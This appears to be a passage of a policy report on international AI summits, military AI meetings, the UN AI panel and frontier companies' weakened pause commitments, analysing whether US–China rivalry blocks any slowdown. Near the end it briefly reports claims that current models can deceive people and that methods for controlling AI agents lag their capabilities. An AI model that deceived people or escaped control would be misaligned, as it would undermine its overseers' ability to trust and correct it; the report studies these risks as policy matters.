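A week before the Paris summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published the first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned through the Bletchley process. Anthropic notes that the report warned of catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Ministers at the Seoul summit had written that they looked forward to reading the report before Paris, but the Paris statement doesn't mention it.

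A footnote limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", which it describes as in line with previous summits. Governments could therefore sign without promising anything about AI in their armed forces, the use that rival states have most reason to fear. The distinction between civil and military AI is also hard to maintain for general-purpose models, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an intelligence agency.

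The EU classed the statement as a non-binding instrument. Officials from its member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and had a final version by 4 February. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy circulated on 7 February, is almost identical to the published text. In one of the few changes, the drafters removed a sentence about having "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance and instead took note of discussions on the subject elsewhere.

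Catastrophic risk and the Seoul thresholds were missing from the text several days before Vance spoke in Paris, so the American refusal to sign can't have caused their omission. The drafters may have left them out to win American support, but the published drafts don't show who asked for which changes.

### Who signed

Press counts of the Paris declaration's signatories range from 58 countries, in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), to 61, in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The Élysée numbered 58 countries in its list on the day, but it entered Estonia twice, so the list contained 57. The Prime Minister of Canada published a list that adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, or 60 signatories with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action counts 61 countries plus those two bodies. The French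 had said that more countries could still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), so the highest figure may include some that joined late.

Six countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Canadian list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The absence of the last four attracted far less attention. A country may be missing because it objected or because it had not got round to signing.

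China signed the Paris declaration, which surprised some observers (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). It also announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, although CSIS notes that the body works differently from the American and British institutes. China's signature shows that it was willing to support international cooperation on AI in general terms. This is not evidence that China would have accepted a limit on its developers, because the declaration did not include one.

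### Complaints about the summit

The Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium on superintelligence, urged countries not to sign the statement because it considered it vague and unambitious. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the statement did not build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and gave no way to hold companies accountable for harm. A government that shared these complaints might have refused to sign because it wanted more restraint.

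Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to make companies be transparent about their safety plans and to measure dangers such as AI helping people make biological weapons. But he was not yet asking anyone to slow AI development. He wrote that democracies had to lead in AI and stop authoritarian states from using it for military dominance, and he urged governments to "accelerate our actions" because AI was accelerating.

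Other critics thought the summit had neglected inequality. Euronews (2025) quotes a researcher, Leslie, who wanted more discussion of fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries. Nicolás Grossman of the Global Center on AI Governance makes a similar complaint in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). In *Expert Comment*, a response from Oxford University, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the language of "AI safety", but they too thought the summit had missed an opportunity. People who wanted AI to be better governed disagreed about whether the summit should have concentrated on frontier AI.

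### Vance's speech

Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he then made four main points. He said that the administration would keep American AI the best in the world and the first choice of other countries, that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", that American AI would remain free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure AI helped workers instead of replacing them.

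He also argued against slowing down, saying that restricting AI's development now would unfairly benefit established companies and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He later said that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

Most of his examples of bad regulation came from Europe. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that its privacy law, the GDPR, burdened small firms with legal costs. He suggested that large companies asked for safety regulation because it protected them from competitors. He still wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI instead of strangling it.

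Vance spoke at length about hostile states without naming China. He warned other countries that buying subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

Vance used his remarks about hostile states to support chip controls and to warn allies about what they bought. When he explained why governments should not restrict AI, he mostly talked about innovation, competition between companies and the cost of European rules. The two arguments are related, because he also said that the United States led in AI and planned to keep its lead. But he did not base his case against regulation on the claim that China would overtake a more careful America. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*,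 which supports the speech, also describes it as mainly a rejection of European-style regulation.

### Why Britain refused

A British government spokesperson explained the refusal to the BBC the same day, saying that Britain agreed with much of the statement but that it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* adds that Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the explanation almost word for word five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that the government intended to propose a law on AI.

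If this explanation is true, Britain refused to sign because the statement did too little about security, which is nearly the opposite of refusing restraint. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, which is consistent with this explanation.

There are reasons to doubt Britain's explanation for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement Britain disagreed with. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had drafted as host and endorsed, dealt much more seriously with the dangers of AI, but it did not settle how to govern AI globally either. A person close to the government also told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", according to the copy of its report in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.

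The two accounts can both be true, because a statement can be too vague about security and too restrictive about something else. The anonymous source did not say which words were too restrictive, but may have meant the environmental promises. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, supported the refusal partly because it doubted that those promises were compatible with the industry's need for more energy.

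Several observers thought that Britain was following the United States. Faisal Lalani, a researcher interviewed by New America, guessed that Britain feared losing American cooperation with its AI institute. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, wondered whether the government was trying to stay on good terms with Trump and American investors. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium at the time, and Britain had decided not to retaliate immediately. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a change of policy.

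A Downing Street spokesperson said "This isn't about the US", and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that the government thought the statement did not reflect its position on opportunity and security. Nobody has produced direct evidence that Washington influenced Britain's decision not to sign, although the timing makes it plausible. Even if Britain did follow Washington, that would be evidence of dependence on an ally rather than of a race with China.

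### Why the United States refused

The American government declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English lawyers. Vance objected to regulation and ideological bias in his speech, but he was discussing AI policy in general. Accounts of why Washington refused this text are therefore inferences, or reports from people outside the American government.

The most direct evidence comes from an official of a signatory country who was at the negotiations. The official told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism (cooperation through international institutions) had put the Americans off. The statement lists such cooperation among its priorities and refers to work by the United Nations, UNESCO, the OECD and other bodies. This is only one anonymous account, but CSIS reports the same objection and adds that Washington disliked the references to inclusivity,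 diversity and the environment.

These objections fit the administration's other decisions. Worldcrunch points out that Trump had already withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, neither of which concerns a race in AI. Tennison was not surprised that the administration would reject a promise of "inclusive, equitable and sustainable AI", since it objected to those words. A year later, the American delegation to the Delhi summit still rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

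There is also some evidence that competition with China contributed. A few weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones at an apparently much lower cost, and Nvidia's share price fell 17%. The Financial Times linked Washington's harder position to its race to stay ahead of China. At the official dinner in Paris, Vance left the room just before China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, spoke. These facts suggest that American officials had the rivalry in mind, and they may have disliked putting their country's name next to China's. But nobody involved in the negotiations has said that China was the reason.

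### Whether rivalry explains what happened in Paris

Four explanations are worth comparing, because they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Race with China | Each racing state refuses anything that would slow it down | China signed and the United States refused, but the statement would not have slowed either |
| Dislike of regulation | Washington attacks regulation in general, including that of its allies | Vance criticised European rules at length |
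| Objections to wording | Washington refuses because of particular language, and would sign a text without it | An official from a signatory country reported an objection to language about multilateralism |
| The host's industrial aims | The agenda moves from danger to investment, whether or not anyone refuses to sign | France and the EU announced large investments, and the drafts already left out catastrophic risk |

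A race with China does not explain the American refusal to sign very well. A state determined to race has no reason to reject a promise that would not constrain it, and might even sign to look responsible. China may have signed for that reason. The United States had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China when it was already restricting China's access to chips.

The comparison with Bletchley is suggestive but not decisive, because three things changed between the two summits. The United States had a new president, the text went from a warning about frontier AI to a broad statement about development and inclusion, and DeepSeek made the competition with China look closer. Any of these could explain why the United States signed at Bletchley but refused in Paris. The change of president is the simplest explanation, because Trump's administration was rejecting international agreements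 in many other fields at the same time.

Dislike of regulation explains Vance's speech better than it explains the American refusal to sign the statement, since the statement imposed no regulation. It may still have contributed to the refusal if officials saw the promise of "international governance" as a step towards rules that would bind American companies. It doesn't explain Britain's refusal well, because Britain was promising to introduce an AI law.

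The simplest explanation for the American refusal to sign is that the United States objected to the wording, but this is hard to separate from a deeper objection to international cooperation. Worldcrunch argues that the real problem was the administration's worldview. One test would be whether Washington signed a later statement without the offending language. If it did, the wording mattered, but if it refused again, it probably objected to joint statements of any kind.

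France's industrial aims may explain why the statement was so weak on safety, though not why two countries refused to sign it. France wanted investors to come to Paris, and a declaration about catastrophic risk would not have encouraged them. The summit's size may also have weakened the text, because more than 100 countries had to agree on the wording. Neither explanation depends on a contest between the United States and China. European leaders were worried about falling behind both countries, but mostly for economic reasons and because they wanted to rely less on foreign technology.

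The disappearance of the Seoul thresholds is more relevant to slowing AI than the two refusals are. Twenty-one countries planned the thresholds and then signed a statement without them. Most of these countries, including Chile, Kenya and Switzerland, were not competing to build frontier AI, so rivalry doesn't directly explain why they let the thresholds go, though it may do so indirectly. Nearly all the companies that the thresholds would have affected were American or Chinese, and smaller countries may have thought it pointless to insist on limits that the United States and China would ignore.

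Rivalry with China could also lie behind the American dislike of regulation. Officials who believe that every rule helps China may come to object by habit, even to a statement that contains no rules. Rivalry would then have contributed to the refusal without anyone mentioning it in the negotiations. The events in Paris don't show whether this happened, because an administration that disliked regulation for purely domestic reasons would have behaved the same way.

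### What a signature was worth

No government in Paris proposed a slowdown. A country that signed the summit statement could still train models of any size, release them at any time and use them in its armed forces. France signed and announced €109 billion of investment at the same summit. If Trump and Starmer, the British prime minister, had also signed, American and British developers would not have had to change their plans.

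Signing required so little of governments that a refusal is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real limit. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that rivalry determines American policy on AI. Suppose also that a government driven by rivalry would refuse a statement like this one 80% of the time, and that a government that simply disliked multilateral agreements would refuse it 70% of the time. After learning of the American refusal, the observer should raise that 50% to only about 53%. The percentages are invented, but the change is small whenever both kinds of government would be likely to refuse.

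The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which shows that two rivals could agree in public that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. This helps, because each government needs to know that the other sees the danger before it can expect restraint. But the declaration left both free to develop AI as fast as they liked, so it doesn't show that they would slow down together.

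A limit on AI development that also applied to China would have been a better test than the Paris statement of whether national-security competition stops states from slowing AI. Washington might reject a limit on American companies alone because it feared China or because it disliked regulation. An offer of a joint limit, with a reliable way to check that China complied, would have made it possible to tell these motives apart, but none of the three summits produced one.

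## The Delhi summit, the military AI meetings and the United Nations since Paris

In February 2026 the United States took a position on three more international texts about AI within 17 days. On 5 February it did not join a declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. On 12 February it voted against appointing the members of a new United Nations scientific panel. By 21 February it had endorsed the declaration of the fourth AI summit, in New Delhi. Trump was president throughout, and competition with China can't have changed much in that time, so the differences between the three texts should help show what Washington objects to.

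### What governments endorsed in Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and opened it to 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by people who attended, describes it as more like a trade show than a policy conference. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agency for rural development. By mid-March, Brookings put the total at about 91. Of the six countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but were missing from the Paris list, all except Türkiye endorsed the Delhi declaration.

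The declaration has sections on seven subjects, including access to computing, skills and energy efficiency, but places no duties on its endorsers. In most sections they "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary project, such as a playbook on training workers or a platform for sharing successful uses of AI. The declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk", or mention frontier models or loss of control. In the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers agree that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" and speak well of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Paris statement was weak on safety, but it did call for AI to be safe.

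In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which includes a discussion of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The summit's declaration does not address it. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

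At the summit, companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI, so that researchers can study its effects on jobs and productivity, and to test their models better in neglected languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and several Indian developers among the companies. Both promises may be useful, but neither limits how fast a company can develop AI.

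### Why Washington signed this time

The Americans had reportedly objected in Paris to language about multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Delhi declaration does not contain the words "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" or "governance". Its drafters named no UN body and promised to respect "national sovereignty". They still wanted AI to use less energy, but mostly for the sake of efficiency and lower costs.

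So the wording mattered, but it is less clear whether Washington had disliked the words themselves or the institutions behind them, because the Indian text left out both. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft circulated on 10 February that is almost identical to the final version, so negotiators had removed or avoided the difficult language well before the delegations arrived. India also wanted many endorsers. Common Dreams quotes India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying during the summit that "we are just trying to maximize the number."

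The American delegation was no friendlier to international rules than before. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who runs the White House's science and technology office, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and advised them against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. Common Dreams concluded from this speech that the United States would probably not endorse the summit's declaration, but it did. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That position fits the American endorsement better than the speech does.

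If the AI race is for market share, competition with China may also have given the United States a reason to sign the declaration, which endorses "wide-scale adoption". Kratsios used the summit to announce loans, a volunteer corps and other help for countries that adopt American AI. Nolan reports that, on the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip-supply alliance meant to counter Chinese efforts in AI.

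Like Vance in Paris, Kratsios gave mainly economic reasons for opposing a focus on safety. He said such a focus inhibited competition, protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He referred to "winning the AI race" and criticized unnamed competitors whose breakthroughs showed signs of American work. But he did not argue that caution would let China overtake the United States.

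Britain signed the Delhi declaration, which makes its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris harder to believe. It had complained then that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. The Delhi declaration has nothing on global governance and only a few general words on security. *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), the government's announcement of its aims for the summit, is about growth, jobs and public services. Britain may have decided that such a vague text wasn't worth a dispute. But it has now made the same choice as the United States at two successive summits, refusing in Paris and signing in Delhi, which strengthens the suspicion that it was following its ally in Paris.

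### Military AI, where rivalry should matter most

The Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI. Governments discuss military uses at a separate series of meetings, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Security competition should be most likely to prevent restraint in military uses of AI.

The first of the military AI meetings, at The Hague in February 2023, produced a "Call to Action" that, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, urges states to make the responsible development and use of military AI a priority. More than 50 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The United States also launched its own declaration at The Hague, which 47 states had endorsed when Vergun wrote *U.S.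 Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

Nearly 100 countries attended the second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Its "Blueprint for Action" was more specific. Endorsers agreed to keep appropriate human involvement in the development and use of military AI, and to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that about 30 others, including China, sent representatives but did not endorse it. Asked about the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred to President Xi's own initiative on AI governance but did not say why China had not endorsed the blueprint, according to Fox News.

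At the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, 85 countries attended and 35 endorsed the outcome on the day. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 endorsing countries on its page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Neither the United States nor China is among them, though RSIS notes that at least one of the two had endorsed every earlier REAIM text.

The A Coruña text, *Pathways to Action*, is the most practical of the three. In it, REAIM (2026) invites states to:

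- review the legality of new weapons that use AI, and consider assessing their risks before using them;
- test military AI for the particular tasks it will perform, and train the people who operate it;
- keep records and clear chains of command, so that a person remains responsible for each decision;
- share information about their policies, consider visits to each other's facilities, and consider ways to communicate in a crisis.

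None of this is binding, and the information-sharing applies only where "consistent with national security". The drafters listed loss of control among the dangers and warned that AGI or even superintelligence might outpace the methods for checking that AI systems are reliable. That is more than governments were willing to write in Paris or Delhi. But the drafters proposed no limit on how capable military AI may become and banned no weapon.

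They also left out human control of nuclear weapons, which had been in the Seoul text. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because states with nuclear weapons don't want conditions on how they use them. All of those states voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks. But the United States had accepted the nuclear clause in 2024, so having the weapons can't be the whole explanation.

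### Why countries stayed out at A Coruña

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has stated the argument from rivalry more clearly than any other official at these meetings. He told Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. He added that the speed at which Russia and China were moving made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on using it responsibly.

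The Netherlands endorsed the text anyway. So did Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and Pakistan, whose rival India did not. Countries in a true prisoner's dilemma would not accept restrictions that their rivals had refused. But the restrictions were mild, and an army at war loses little by agreeing to "consider" risk assessments. It also has its own reasons to want weapons that work as intended.

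Delegates also told Waldersee that some countries hesitated because they did not know how relations between the United States and Europe would develop. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies than before. The first reason concerns a quarrel between allies, while the second could reflect either fear of adversaries or an ordinary reluctance to make promises that others might later hold a government to.

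The American position had changed before the meeting. Just Security predicted that the United States would not take an active part, and linked this to a Pentagon AI strategy of 9 January that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The strategy accepts any lawful use of AI. This attitude may well come from a wish to stay ahead of China, but China was also a rival in 2023 and 2024, when the United States endorsed both REAIM texts, including the second, which China did not endorse.

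China sent an arms control official, Li Chijiang, who presented its idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and called for prudence, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Both countries therefore accept some of the declaration's principles, though neither joined it. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also said, according to AsiaOne, that Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Perhaps each country will accept such a principle when the other does so at the same time, as in a trust game, or perhaps they prefer to deal with each other directly. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, think the two countries' detachment from REAIM may be temporary.

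### The United Nations panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly decided by consensus in August 2025 to set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments would discuss how to govern it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote that same day on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to oppose it. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too, but did not.

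American opposition soon became open. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that when governments discussed AI at the UN, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance", and only the United States pushed back. On 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a vote on the appointment of the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Newsday.

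The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Unlike in Paris or Delhi, an American official here cited rivalry between states as a reason for opposing an international text on AI.

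But the panel can't regulate or stifle anything, because it only reviews existing research and writes an annual report. The delegate must have been worried about what the panel might lead to, or about the UN taking up AI at all, and she also spoke of sovereignty and the UN's "core missions". China competes in the same technologies but voted for the panel. It had less reason to object, because it often sides with developing countries, which form a majority at the UN. At the vote, it asked the panel to give priority to helping countries build their own AI capacity.

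The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent an adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without "being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). His definition sounds like a reply to American pressure on other countries not to buy from China. Neither government proposed slowing AI in these speeches.

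The scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act on a danger once the evidence about it is clear. Its leaders declined to recommend any policy because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

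Before the dialogue, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most participating groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first. For most countries, which have no frontier developers, the urgent problem is getting access to AI. They would have little interest in a slowdown even if the United States and China had good relations, though a slowdown would need the agreement of those two far more than that of the other 191 UN members.

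The United States and China are each building their own international group, and both groups promote the spread of AI. At a Pax Silica meeting in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report a discussion in which participants thought the Chinese organisation was more for show than a source of clear commitments, and several also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer.

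### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, a month after the UN's second Global Dialogue in New York. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss federal communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as seizing AI's opportunities and encouraging its safe and responsible use. A limit on development would not fit easily under either priority, but the Swiss government says it has left the plan open enough to respond to events. It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the summit and look for possible outcomes. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit, in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

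### The meetings compared

| Meeting | Date | Support | Binding? | Limit on AI development? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 countries | No | None | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | None | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul summit, ministers' statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | None, but plans for risk thresholds | Endorsed | Did not |
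| REAIM, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 countries | No | None | Endorsed | Did not |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | 58 countries and two regional bodies | No | None | Refused | Endorsed |
| REAIM, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 countries | No | None | Did not | Did not |
| UN vote on the scientific panel | February 2026 | 117 countries | No duties for states | None | Against | In favour |
| Delhi summit | February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No | None | Endorsed | Endorsed |
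| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | July 2026 | 163 countries present, no text to sign | No | None | Attended | Attended |

At the main summits, the number of countries endorsing the text rose from 27 in Seoul to 87 in Delhi, while its content shrank from plans for risk thresholds to a list of voluntary projects. Longer guest lists explain part of the rise, but not why five of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list endorsed the emptier text in Delhi.

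The military meetings fit the pattern less well. The 2024 text was more specific than the 2023 one and still gained support. In 2026 the share of those present who endorsed the text fell from about two thirds to just over half. The 2026 text was more demanding in practice, but it had also dropped the nuclear clause, and relations between the United States and Europe had deteriorated, so the higher demands can't be the only cause.

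American endorsements have depended more on who is president than on the state of the rivalry with China. President Biden's government endorsed all four texts issued during his term, including two that China did not endorse. President Trump's government has endorsed one of three and voted against the UN panel. China's endorsements have depended more on how specific the text was. It endorsed the broad declarations at The Hague, Bletchley, Paris and Delhi, but not the three more specific texts.

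The United States and China endorsed the same text only at The Hague, Bletchley and Delhi, and each text left both free to develop AI as they wished. The weak version of the claim about rivalry predicts this, since rivals have more to lose from specific promises. But a host that wants as many signatures as possible will also produce vague texts, even if none of the participating states are rivals.

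## Companies' promises to hold back, and their call in 2026 for slower development

None of the AI summits limited how fast governments could develop AI, but in Seoul companies made a promise that could have slowed some of them down. Three leading developers have since weakened promises of this kind, and in September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Companies compete with each other as well as with developers in a rival state, and the reasons they gave help show which kind of competition kept them from slowing down.

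### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, to which sixteen organisations had agreed. AGORA's copy lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, among them.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the time of the Paris summit, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The framework would explain how the company measured those risks and at what thresholds they became intolerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that, in the most extreme cases, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

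This went further than anything governments accepted at the summits, because it covered the development of a model as well as its release. But Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* makes clear that each company decided for itself which risks were intolerable. A company that reached its threshold could therefore move it and still keep its promise. The companies had agreed to work with governments on the thresholds before the Paris summit, where governments dropped the subject.

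METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, out of twenty that had signed by then. The twelve included the leading American developers, though xAI had only a draft ready for Paris. Zhipu was not among them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These low scores suggest that most frameworks would do little to slow a company that wanted to continue, but they do not prove that any company broke its promise, because the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text.

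### Three promises that companies weakened

| Company and date | Earlier promise | Later version | Competition cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons designed to injure people, and no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Between states |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | To continue developing only models whose risk was "high" or lower after safeguards | "We may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Between developers |
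| Anthropic, February 2026 | To "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind | To delay development only if it is ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Between developers |

Google was the only one of the three to cite rivalry between states. In a blog post about the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika mentioned a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. Google also had a commercial reason for the change, because armed forces are customers. The old pledge restricted how people could use Google's AI, not how fast Google developed it, so dropping the pledge did not end a commitment to slow down.

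OpenAI's clause concerns "another frontier AI developer", which could be a Chinese company or one in OpenAI's own city. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's caution depend partly on that of its least careful competitor. If every developer adopted such a clause, all of them could stay careful until one stopped, as in a trust game.

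Anthropic's change is the most relevant to slowing AI, because the company had explicitly promised to pause. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers then issued similar policies. These policies tied each level of capability to a level of protection, so a developer was supposed to wait if its protections were not ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine in February 2026 that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

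*The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the revision, explains Anthropic's reasoning that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, those with weaker protections set the pace, and the careful one becomes less able to do safety research on the most capable models. The commentary takes this argument seriously but concludes from it that voluntary promises cannot be the final authority on safety. A participant in a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong was harsher, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" and saying that Anthropic should never have published it. The participant thought Anthropic was right to abandon the promise, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its word.

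Anthropic's argument also assumes that rivals will not stop, but the rivals are companies rather than states, so the argument would be just as strong if all of them were American.

### The call for slower development

People inside and outside the companies were discussing slower development well before September 2026. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, quotes an open letter that asked for government support for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

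On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, drawing wide attention with his warning that the company was acting irresponsibly with a technology that threatened humanity. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival developers. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service. A pause in training would have freed some computing power, so safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason for considering one.

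Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, which gives researchers something to study.

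Competition with China had not eased between 2023 and 2026, and by most measures the American lead had shrunk. Amodei changed his mind because of what AI could do. His change of mind is evidence against the strong claim that no one will slow down while a rival continues, but it is consistent with the weak claim that a big enough danger can outweigh the rivalry.

The heads of three other companies supported him the same day, but they promised much less than the headlines suggested:

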